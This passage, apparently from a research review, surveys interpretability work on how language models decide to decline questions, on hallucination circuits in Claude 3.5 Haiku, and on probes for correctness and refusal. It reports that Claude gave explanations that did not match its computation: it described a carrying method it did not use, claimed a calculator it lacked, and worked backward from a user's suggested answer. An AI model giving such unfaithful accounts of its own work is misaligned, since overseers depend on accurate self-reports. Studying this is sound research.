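### Whether the model relies on the features

A feature could represent familiarity and still play a large part in the model's decision to decline. Ferrando's steering results suggest that it does, but those experiments set the feature to values far outside its natural range. Che and Li therefore set the "unknown" feature to one of two values at the last token of the name and changed nothing else.

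| Value of the "unknown" feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, as reached by the original steering | 49.0% |

The change at the natural value was too small to distinguish from chance. Che and Li also ran a test that needs no chosen value. They paired questions about known and unknown names and swapped the feature's value between them. The chat model declined the unknown questions more often, by 27.7 percentage points. Giving a known name the feature value of an unknown one should close that gap if the feature is enough to cause the difference. They measured

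share of gap closed = (rate after the swap − rate before) / 27.7

and obtained 0.12, or about 3 percentage points. The reverse swap removed 0.07 of the gap. For the "known" feature, the two figures were 0.05 and 0.20. None of these four effects was clearly different from zero.

The method can detect larger effects. When Che and Li set a separate instruction-refusal direction to a natural value, refusals rose by 29 percentage points. But the swaps changed only one token at one layer, and the model may carry the same information elsewhere. Removing the instruction-refusal direction at one place lowered refusals by about 5 points, whereas removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45 points. This difference may explain why Ferrando's edit to the weights affected refusals so much. That edit also removed anything other features wrote along the same direction, so it does not isolate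 the "unknown" feature.

Other studies have also found features that detect unknown names but do not control whether the model answers. Galeone and colleagues found another Gemma 2 2B feature that was active for 88% of their invented names and none of the real ones. Raising it to as much as 50 times its normal strength did not change the number of refusals. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a replication on the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, in which one feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. A simple probe reached 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. Steering with the feature had no effect on refusals.

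Vicentino then ablated the top 200 features together. This had a much larger effect than ablating random features, but it made the model worse. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to 0%. A larger effect than random ablation therefore does not show that an intervention adjusts the model's judgment of what it knows.

Directions built from averages over many examples seem to have more influence than single features. Brzezinka subtracted Gemma 4 12B's average activation for unfamiliar athletes from its average for famous ones and used the difference to steer the model. Steering away from familiarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward it lowered refusals about unfamiliar and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal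 and mostly garbled the text. As in Ferrando's experiments, the steering was strong, and Brzezinka applied it at every position in the reply. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder independently found directions linked to invented facts about unknown names and used them to steer a model.

Che and Li tested averaged directions at natural values. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unknown name into a question about a known one closed 0.89 of the gap, but the reverse swap removed only 0.07. In Gemma 2 2B, the first swap closed 0.27 and the reverse removed 0.61. The Llama direction is therefore nearly enough to make the model decline, though the model can decline almost as often without it. Gemma depends more on its direction to decline, but the direction is not enough by itself.

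### An older signal put to a new use

Ferrando and colleagues used dictionaries from base models, while most of the refusals they studied came from chat models. They conclude that post-training gave an existing mechanism a new use. Ward and colleagues later made a similar argument about the tendency of reasoning models to reconsider steps.

This origin makes it unlikely that the features began as representations of the Assistant or its limits. A base model has to predict text about people it has read about thousands of times and people it has never encountered, and it predicts better if it can distinguish them. It can predict a particular team for a famous player, but for an unfamiliar one it does better to spread its probability over many teams. A feature for familiarity or a feature for the network's stored knowledge would help with this, whether or not the model ever learned to say "I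 don't know", so we can't tell from the features' origin which of the two readings is correct.

Galeone and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B along a direction taken from the model's output weights. This direction favors cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", over confident ones, such as "The". In the base model, activations for questions about real things were further toward the cautious end than those for questions about invented things. In the chat model, the order was reversed. The relation between this direction and one for refusal was almost identical in the two models, so post-training seems to have moved the activations along an existing direction without changing it. Anthropic researchers have traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a default refusal.

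Some models don't learn to act on the signal. In Brzezinka's larger comparison, the biggest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM (another Polish family) models never declined in 1,600 answers each, though probes could distinguish real from invented names in all three. Gemma 4 12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% for cities. It seems to have learned to be cautious about people, so its refusals are a poor measure of its knowledge.

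In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues tried to make models use such signals more consistently by training the effect of steering into a model's weights, so that nobody has to monitor and steer the model while it runs. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognize 14% to 20% of made-up names as specific people.

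## The circuit behind "I don't know" and a mistaken self-explanation

The Gemma experiments did not establish what activates an "unknown" feature or which other features it affects. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found features that make Claude decline a question unless other features suppress them. They also asked Claude how it had added two numbers and compared its explanation with the features that had produced the sum.

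### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one output token. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges show how much each feature raised or lowered another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude's activations. Because a feature can contribute to later layers as well as its own, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

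ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

where a(k) holds the strengths of the features at layer k and W(k→ℓ) holds the directions they add at layer ℓ. Substituting these estimates for the real MLP outputs gives a "replacement model", which is built from features that people can try to label. It is a rough substitute. For a smaller research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases.

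To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that its output matches Claude's exactly. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, in the form of "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, and some scaling factors, at the values they had in Claude. With these fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear, so the edge from feature s to feature t is

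A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the strength of s and w combines all the direct paths from s to t. If s has a strength of 3 and w is −0.5, the edge is −1.5. The edges into t add up to its total input, and t is active only if the total exceeds a threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

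The result describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change the features inside Claude and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For example, the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

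### Declining by default

Claude completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt had no chat formatting. Batkin is an invented name, so Claude had to guess. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of that apology. Features related to sports pushed Claude toward naming a sport, but "can't answer" features pushed harder toward the apology. The "can't answer" features respond to text in which an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to respond. In the graph, they received input from features active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, so declining seems to be Claude's default at the start of every chat.

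"Unknown name" features added to this inclination. Both the tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activated them, so Claude also seems to treat names as unfamiliar by default.

When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, Claude answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it can't show why a feature stayed off. The researchers had to compare the two prompts to find which features were missing, then trace the inputs to those features. They found that features for Michael Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features.

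Most of the interventions supported this account. Raising the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Claude name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), lowering the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features had a similar effect. Lowering the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes made Claude reply with a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

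Raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Claude decline, although raising Gemma's "unknown" feature had made that model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Perhaps the "known answer" features, which were still active, kept the "can't answer" features off. The interventions also worked only at strengths well above the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

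The pickleball answer suggests that the "can't answer" features concern what the Assistant can say in a conversation rather than gaps in the network's knowledge. The network had the same stored facts in both settings, but it produced an apology only when writing the Assistant's lines. A feature for knowledge gaps should also be active in the unfinished sentence. The "unknown name" features are better candidates for such a feature, and comparing their activity in the two settings would be a simple test.

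### A familiar name and a false citation

The same circuit can help explain a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment.

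For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the "known answer" features were. Raising the "known answer" features made Claude invent a paper. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lowering them substantially strengthened the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and Claude eventually declined to answer.

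Some made-up numbers show how weak suppression can be enough. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2.

| Input to the feature | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for a chat with an assistant | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| "Unknown name" features | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Known answer" and "known entity" features | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Total | 6 | −2 | 1 |

Only Batkin's total passes the threshold. Karpathy's name produces half as much suppression as Jordan's, but nothing else favors declining strongly enough, so Claude answers. Removing the suppression would raise Karpathy's total to 4, and Claude would decline.

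Once Claude has begun to name a paper, a famous one from the right field is a reasonable guess. The mistake came earlier, when nothing stopped Claude from answering. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude may use different circuits to judge whether a question is answerable and to compute the answer. If so, the "known answer" features can be active even when no answer is available.

This counts against taking the features' label literally. Claude recognized Karpathy's name but did not produce a paper he had written, and the features followed familiarity rather than recall. They may still carry some information about knowledge, since they were stronger for Jordan. But Jordan is also far more famous, so comparing the two men can't show whether the strength reflects knowledge or familiarity.

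The features might instead represent that Claude knows *something* about Karpathy, which is true, while the rest of the circuit works as if that were enough to answer any question about him. Anthropic describes these misfires as cases where Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. In the Karpathy example, however, Claude also knew his field, deep learning, and based its guess on it.

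Asking several questions about the same person would help show whether the features concern the person or the answer. They concern the person if they are as active for a question about Karpathy's papers as for one about his field, and the answer if they weaken when the model lacks the particular fact. The "can't answer" features suit this test better than Gemma's name features because they act at the start of the reply, when the model has read the whole question.

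Lindsey and colleagues write that the mechanism could underlie a simple form of metacognition. They are unsure whether it reflects deeper awareness of what Claude knows or just a plausible guess based on who the question is about. They add that the "known answer" features seem quite general and respond to more than familiar names, so deeper awareness remains possible.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

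Arithmetic makes it easier to compare a model's account of itself with what the model did. The graph for "36+59=" has two main paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

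The "6 + 9" feature acts like an entry in an addition table. Features for particular combinations have to come first, because no feature can recognize a sum in general directly from the two numbers. A feature's total input from two numbers x and y is the sum of what each contributes, say f(x) + g(y). Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active whenever this total is above zero, and that it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are both positive. Added together, they equal f(1) + g(3) plus f(2) + g(4), so at least one of those is positive too, and the feature must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

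Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the sign of features in Claude. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 shut down the final-digit path but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But the same change to the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, so the researchers advise against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the approximate-size path but not the final-digit path.

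The "6 + 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In one academic citation, it was active where Claude predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. Replacing it with a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

### The explanation Claude gave

In a chat, the researchers asked Claude for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, Claude said it had used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 9.

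The researchers traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as in the bare problem, so being in a chat had not made Claude switch to the school method. Part of its explanation was close to the truth, since a feature for 6 + 9 did supply the final 5. But the graph has no step that carries a 1 or adds the tens digits, and Claude's explanation left out the estimate of the sum's size.

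Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal computation predicted the right digits, and no text described that computation. Training does not require the features that explain a sum to receive information from the features that compute it.

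How language models add is somewhat disputed. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their part of a 2025 review of circuit research, cite evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix in activation space and add them using something like trigonometry. Transcoders can split such a shape into many separate table entries, so the "6 + 9" feature may be partly a product of the method. This affects the description of the process more than the comparison with Claude's explanation, because neither the helix account nor the table account involves carrying a 1.

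The example is strong evidence that one self-report did not come from the features that computed the answer. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers traced the answer "95" and inferred the source of the explanation from its content. A more direct test would alter the addition features and check whether the explanation changes. This would be useful even for correct explanations. If Claude really had carried the 1, its explanation would have been true, but it could still have come from imitation rather than from the process it described.

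Some of Claude's other self-reports may still depend on the relevant internal states. Addition is an unfavorable case because the training text is full of explanations that fit human methods. When Claude said it had no reliable information about Batson's papers, its statement did depend on an internal state, since raising the "known answer" features without changing the question made Claude give a false citation instead. That state may have represented unfamiliarity rather than a failed attempt to recall a paper.

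The paper's examples of written reasoning also vary in whether Claude's account of its work matches its features. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. When the user suggested an answer to the cosine problem, Claude worked backward from it to an intermediate step that would lead to it. Changing the user's suggestion changed Claude's reasoning about the cosine, but not its answer for the square root. Claude wrote this reasoning before its final answer, and the reasoning could influence that answer, so it is not quite the same as an explanation given afterward.

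### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but may not operate in others. The Karpathy graph therefore explains one false citation but doesn't show how often Claude's false citations arise this way.

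Even a successful graph shows only part of the computation, and in some graphs error nodes hide the important steps. For example, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious code. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The replacement model may also reach Claude's output through different steps. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

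Labels can also be wrong. Working only from example texts, the researchers at first thought the "6 + 9" feature represented a sum ending in 5. They were able to correct the label because they could plot any addition feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There is no such complete list of situations in which a chatbot might lack an answer, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labeling errors to be worse among the dozens of features related to refusal.

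Other groups have since repeated the method, mostly on small open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the resulting graphs are generally sensible, with some missing or uninterpretable parts. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used it to study how GPT-2 judges which of two numbers is greater. This work is good evidence for the method, but a result about number comparison in GPT-2 can't confirm the "can't answer" circuit in Claude.

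Attention may be the most serious omission for questions about knowledge. The graphs treat each head's attention pattern as fixed, so they can't show how a feature redirects attention. In Gemma, the "unknown" features seem to work partly by reducing later heads' attention to a name. If Claude's "unknown name" features do the same, the published graphs would not show that effect.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, they found that Claude attended to 1945 partly because a "correct answer" feature was active there, which the original graph had missed. Their method explains the score at each position separately, so working out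 why a head did not attend to another position still takes manual inspection.

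## Whether confidence and refusal signals come from the model or the question

Claude's "can't answer" features may reflect what the model can recall, or only a guess based on who the question is about. The same doubt applies to any internal signal that predicts whether a model will answer correctly or decline. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) argued that large language models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right. Other researchers then trained probes to predict correctness from activations and reported accuracies of 80% to 90%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) points out that few of them checked how well the question alone predicts correctness.

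### Errors that the question predicts

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half about the 1990s and half about events after its training data ended. It gets 45 of the older ones right and 5 of the recent ones. A probe on its activations then predicts which answers are right with 92% accuracy, but a rule that checks only the year in the question would score 90%. The activations have to represent the year because it is in the text, so the probe may have learned little more than that questions about recent years are hard.

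The remedy is to train a second classifier that sees only the question, and to score the probe by its lead:

margin = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the best question-only classifier

In the example, the probe beats a coin toss by 42 percentage points, but its margin is only 2.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several cues of this kind besides dates. A model may be better at science than at history, so the topic predicts its errors. A guess on a two-option question is right half the time, so the form of the question also predicts errors. Some answer keys list only one of several correct answers, which makes certain kinds of question look harder than they are.

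To measure the combined effect of such cues, the researchers used sBERT, a text encoder that is probably too small to store many facts. A classifier trained on its output predicted Llama 3 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets, without access to Llama. The feature that best predicted Gemma 2B's errors in Ferrando's study scored within the same range. The models and questions differ, but a score in this range should be compared with that of a classifier given only the questions.

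On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, sBERT reached 0.83 and a probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.89. When the researchers trained and tested the classifiers on different topics, sBERT fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the probe's lead roughly doubled. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain useful information beyond the topic. That information may not be about Llama itself, though, because an 8-billion-parameter model also represents the meaning of questions better than a small encoder does.

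Some datasets use labels that do not depend on the model being tested. SelfAware, designed to test whether models know their limits, labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable regardless of what a model has learned about mountains. Seo and colleagues argue that sorting such questions takes reading comprehension, not self-awareness.

### Old but obscure questions

Kazei built a dataset, ConfabQA, that breaks the usual link between date and difficulty. Of its 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, 143 are about well-known facts from before the models' training data ended, and 488 are about later events. The other 153 are about old but obscure facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The answers to these were probably in the training data, but a small model is likely to get them wrong.

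Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the recent ones. Overall, it gave 235 correct answers and 402 wrong ones. It declined to answer 147 times, always on recent questions.

Kazei trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. He compared each probe with four question-only classifiers. One used the words in the question, and another used simple measurements such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. The third also used the subject area, and the fourth also used which of the three categories the question belonged to. The table gives the results for Qwen, with each probe taken from its best layer.

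| What the classifiers had to predict | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best question-only classifier | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not, older questions | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not, obscure questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Declined or wrong, all questions | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
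| Declined or wrong, recent questions | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The probe for correctness on older questions beats simple guessing by 32 points, but the question alone accounts for 29 of them. All three margins for correctness are within the variation between different splits of the data.

The margins for refusals are about four times that variation. The +9.6 margin is the more informative of the two because the refusals and wrong answers in that row are all about recent events, so the date alone can't separate them. Qwen's activations therefore help predict whether it will decline or make something up, beyond what these classifiers could extract from the question.

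Gemma 2 2B had a larger margin for refusals, +16.3 points, while Llama 3.2 3B had a margin of +2.2, which is within the noise. Llama declined 97.5% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, so the question-only classifier already scored 93.6% and left the probe little room to improve. On two other factual question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe for Llama's refusals had margins of +18.4 and +25.4.

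The contrast between refusals and correctness in Qwen partly depends on who graded the answers. Qwen did the original grading. When Google's Gemini regraded the answers using web searches, the refusal probe's lead over the word-based classifier fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's lead rose from 6.0 to 9.8. These figures don't contradict the small margins in the table, because the word-based classifier is not the strongest of the four for correctness, but they make the difference between the two signals less certain.

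### A larger correctness signal in Llama

The result for correctness also depends on the model. Kazei recalculated the margins on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B had margins of +4.4 and +9.6 points, while Llama had +24.9 and +21.3.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap. Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model, but its margin on PopQA was only +5.8. Refusals explain only a small part of it. Llama refuses far more often than Qwen, and the probe might have scored well by detecting refusals, which count as failures to answer correctly. When Kazei removed the refusals, Llama's margins were still +20.8 and +17.7.

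Llama's signal also transferred better between datasets. Kazei trained each probe on one of the three datasets and tested it on the other two without retraining. Llama's probes kept 81% of their lead over a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome, while Gemma's and Qwen's did worse than that baseline on average. Kazei did not subtract the question-only score in this comparison, so some of the transfer could come from a cue that works in all three datasets, such as how famous the subject is.

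Kazei suggests that the difference comes from post-training. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to decline them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Learning to decline the right questions could require a usable signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. However, Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with this stage and one without.

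The question-only classifiers in this study are simple, so even a large margin over them might reflect the model's better understanding of the question. A more demanding comparison uses a second language model that has read the same question.

### Predicting one model's errors from another

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model of similar size. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Across the full set of questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations often predicted the other models' errors best.

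The researchers saw that this comparison could miss a signal private to each model. On about 80% of the factual questions, a pair of models either both succeeded or both failed, so if Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will succeed, they will usually predict Llama's success too.

So they tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations did better than the best outside probe for all three models on all three sets of factual questions. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, which is like raising an AUROC from 0.50 to 0.525. There was no advantage for mathematics.

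This test handicaps the outside probes, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed supports the wrong prediction. The same handicap applied in mathematics, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. The advantage for facts was also close to zero in early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onward, as expected if it comes from what each model retrieves from memory. Whether a model can solve a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem, which any model can read.

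This is some of the better evidence that activations contain model-specific information about correctness. A probe could predict errors by detecting the retrieved facts themselves, or their absence, so the result doesn't require a feature that represents whether retrieval succeeded.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison with larger models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. When both could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. The researchers then hid the answers to remove this advantage and still concluded that the models had little special knowledge of their own correctness. Agreement between the two models could have hidden a small private signal here as well.

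Another way to control for the question is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, surface features predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. Between two answers to the same question, the activations still carried a signal about correctness. Question difficulty can't explain that signal, though the wording of a partly written answer might.

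### Self-reports that the input predicts

Question-only classifiers are also useful when a model makes the prediction itself. Ji-An and colleagues devised a task in which a model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations and has to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues examined whether a model needs access to those activations to succeed.

The sentences describe everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". In one version, researchers train a probe on the model's activations to detect wrongdoing, then label each sentence with the probe's output. The model could predict these labels by judging whether the action is wrong, without any information about its activations.

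To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was arbitrary, but it still defined a real property of the activations that a model with access to them could in principle report. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. This is good evidence that the original success relied on meaning, but weaker evidence that Llama has no access to its activations, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a limited number of examples.

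In another version, the labels come from the directions along which the activations vary most. Here the researchers trained simple classifiers on the words' input vectors, which the model had not yet processed, and these classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions.

They found the same pattern in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has stored, for instance by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measure from the activations how strongly the model favors each answer, sort the results into three levels, and ask the model to predict the level.

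| Model | What is measured | Model's own accuracy | Classifier that sees two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Strength of the stored answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Strength of the contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Strength of the stored answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Strength of the contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier received only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no indication that the prompt contained a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on how common the names are, since models recall facts about common names more reliably. The models may have used the same cue, in which case their predictions could be partly accurate without drawing on the measured states.

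### The opening words of a refusal

Qwen's refusals had a clear margin over the question, so the next step is to find out what that signal represents. Kazei looked for directions in Qwen's final layer that separate questions it declines from questions it answers wrongly, and obtained three candidates:

- the direction the probe had learned;
- feature 2191 from the Qwen-Scope dictionary;
- a direction trained to make the first word of a refusal as likely as possible.

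The angles between the three directions range from 50 to 81 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space this large would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the three overlap but are far from identical. Steering Qwen with any of them made it begin its answer like a refusal on most of the questions it had previously answered wrong.

Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The ten words the probe's direction promotes most are all versions of "as", and feature 2191 promotes "as" in both English and Chinese. Adding feature 2191 strongly enough changed the first word of the response to a typical refusal opening for all 30 questions tested.

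Most of the replies did not end as refusals. For example, before steering, Qwen wrongly named Luis Llosa as the director of *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. After steering, its reply began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong. Kazei then forced the first word without changing any activations and compared the results on the same 30 questions.

| Change | Replies that ended as refusals |
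|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Steering with the probe's direction | 30% |
| Steering with feature 2191 | 27% to 30%, depending on strength |
| Forcing the first word "As" | 37% |
| Forcing the first word "No" | 27% |

Steering therefore had no more effect than the word itself. A feature for "I don't know this" should also affect the text after the opening, for example by making Qwen less likely to name a director.

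However, the agreement between steering and forcing follows partly from the design. Kazei added the directions after Qwen's last layer, at the final token of the prompt. A change there affects the choice of the first word, but later tokens can't attend to it, so steering could influence the rest of the reply only through that word. An earlier layer might still compute whether Qwen can answer correctly, and the final layer might then turn the result into "As".

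Other results also suggest that the refusal signal reflects a way of speaking. Feature 2191 was active on every question Qwen declined, but also on 49% of those it answered wrongly, so it is a poor indicator of whether Qwen has recognized a gap in its knowledge. Several related features concern style, including official language, polite phrasing and apologies. At the strongest steering setting, every reply to questions that Qwen had originally answered correctly began like a refusal, but 53% still gave the right fact. Steering away from refusal mostly replaced refusals with false answers.

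The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but Qwen's refusals did not begin with "Sorry", and strengthening the feature never made them do so.

Kazei found no corresponding feature for made-up answers, but the dictionary could easily have missed one, because it came from Qwen's base model and captured only about half of the variation in the chat model's activations. The features that best distinguished wrong answers from right ones mostly concerned phrasing or topics such as awards. He concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default, and that references to recent dates seem to trigger refusals, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default.

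In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei steered at layer 19, where a change can affect more than the first word. Steering at strengths below the typical length of the activations turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Much stronger steering raised the share to 87%. Without a test that forces Gemma's opening words, it is unclear whether the layer 19 direction does more than select them.

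### Harmful requests and the tendency to refuse

Safety refusals make it easier to separate signals about the model from signals about the request. Harmfulness is a property of the request that usually coincides with the model's decision to refuse, but models sometimes refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these exceptions to look for two signals. According to their online summary of the same title, they compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so harmful requests that the model accepted fell among the accepted harmless ones.

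The researchers computed a direction for harmfulness at the first place and one for refusal at the second. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the directions represented different things. They therefore added a question to the request about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

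For a harmless request, the normal answer is "No". Steering toward harmfulness changed it to "Certainly", while steering toward refusal generally left it as "No". The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence for a harmfulness signal separate from refusal, because a direction that only promoted refusals should not produce that answer.

The second result is harder to interpret. A reader of the summary pointed out that the researchers counted "No" as a refusal, although answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may simply promote words models use to refuse. If it promotes "No", the answer would stay the same whether or not the model's judgment of harm had changed.

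The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did. This is consistent with the harmfulness direction representing the content of requests and the refusal direction representing the model's response, which is similar in every case.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined a related distinction in four open models, deriving directions for moral content by comparing average activations on moral and neutral texts. In every model, the refusal direction overlapped less with these directions than a held-out moral direction did. This supports the distinction, but comparing directions does not test it causally.

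The same study compared the direction for refusing with one for judging an action to be wrong, both measured just before the reply. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the cosine between them was 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It was 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. Activations at this position vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions can have cosines of 0.4 or more by chance. The evidence that the two directions are separate is reasonably good in OLMo and Llama but marginal in Qwen.

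To find out what refusals depend on, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo's moral representation between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Copying more of the representation had a growing effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusals stopped growing once a single direction for harm had been copied. This was not the case in Llama, where refusals depended on a wider range of moral content.

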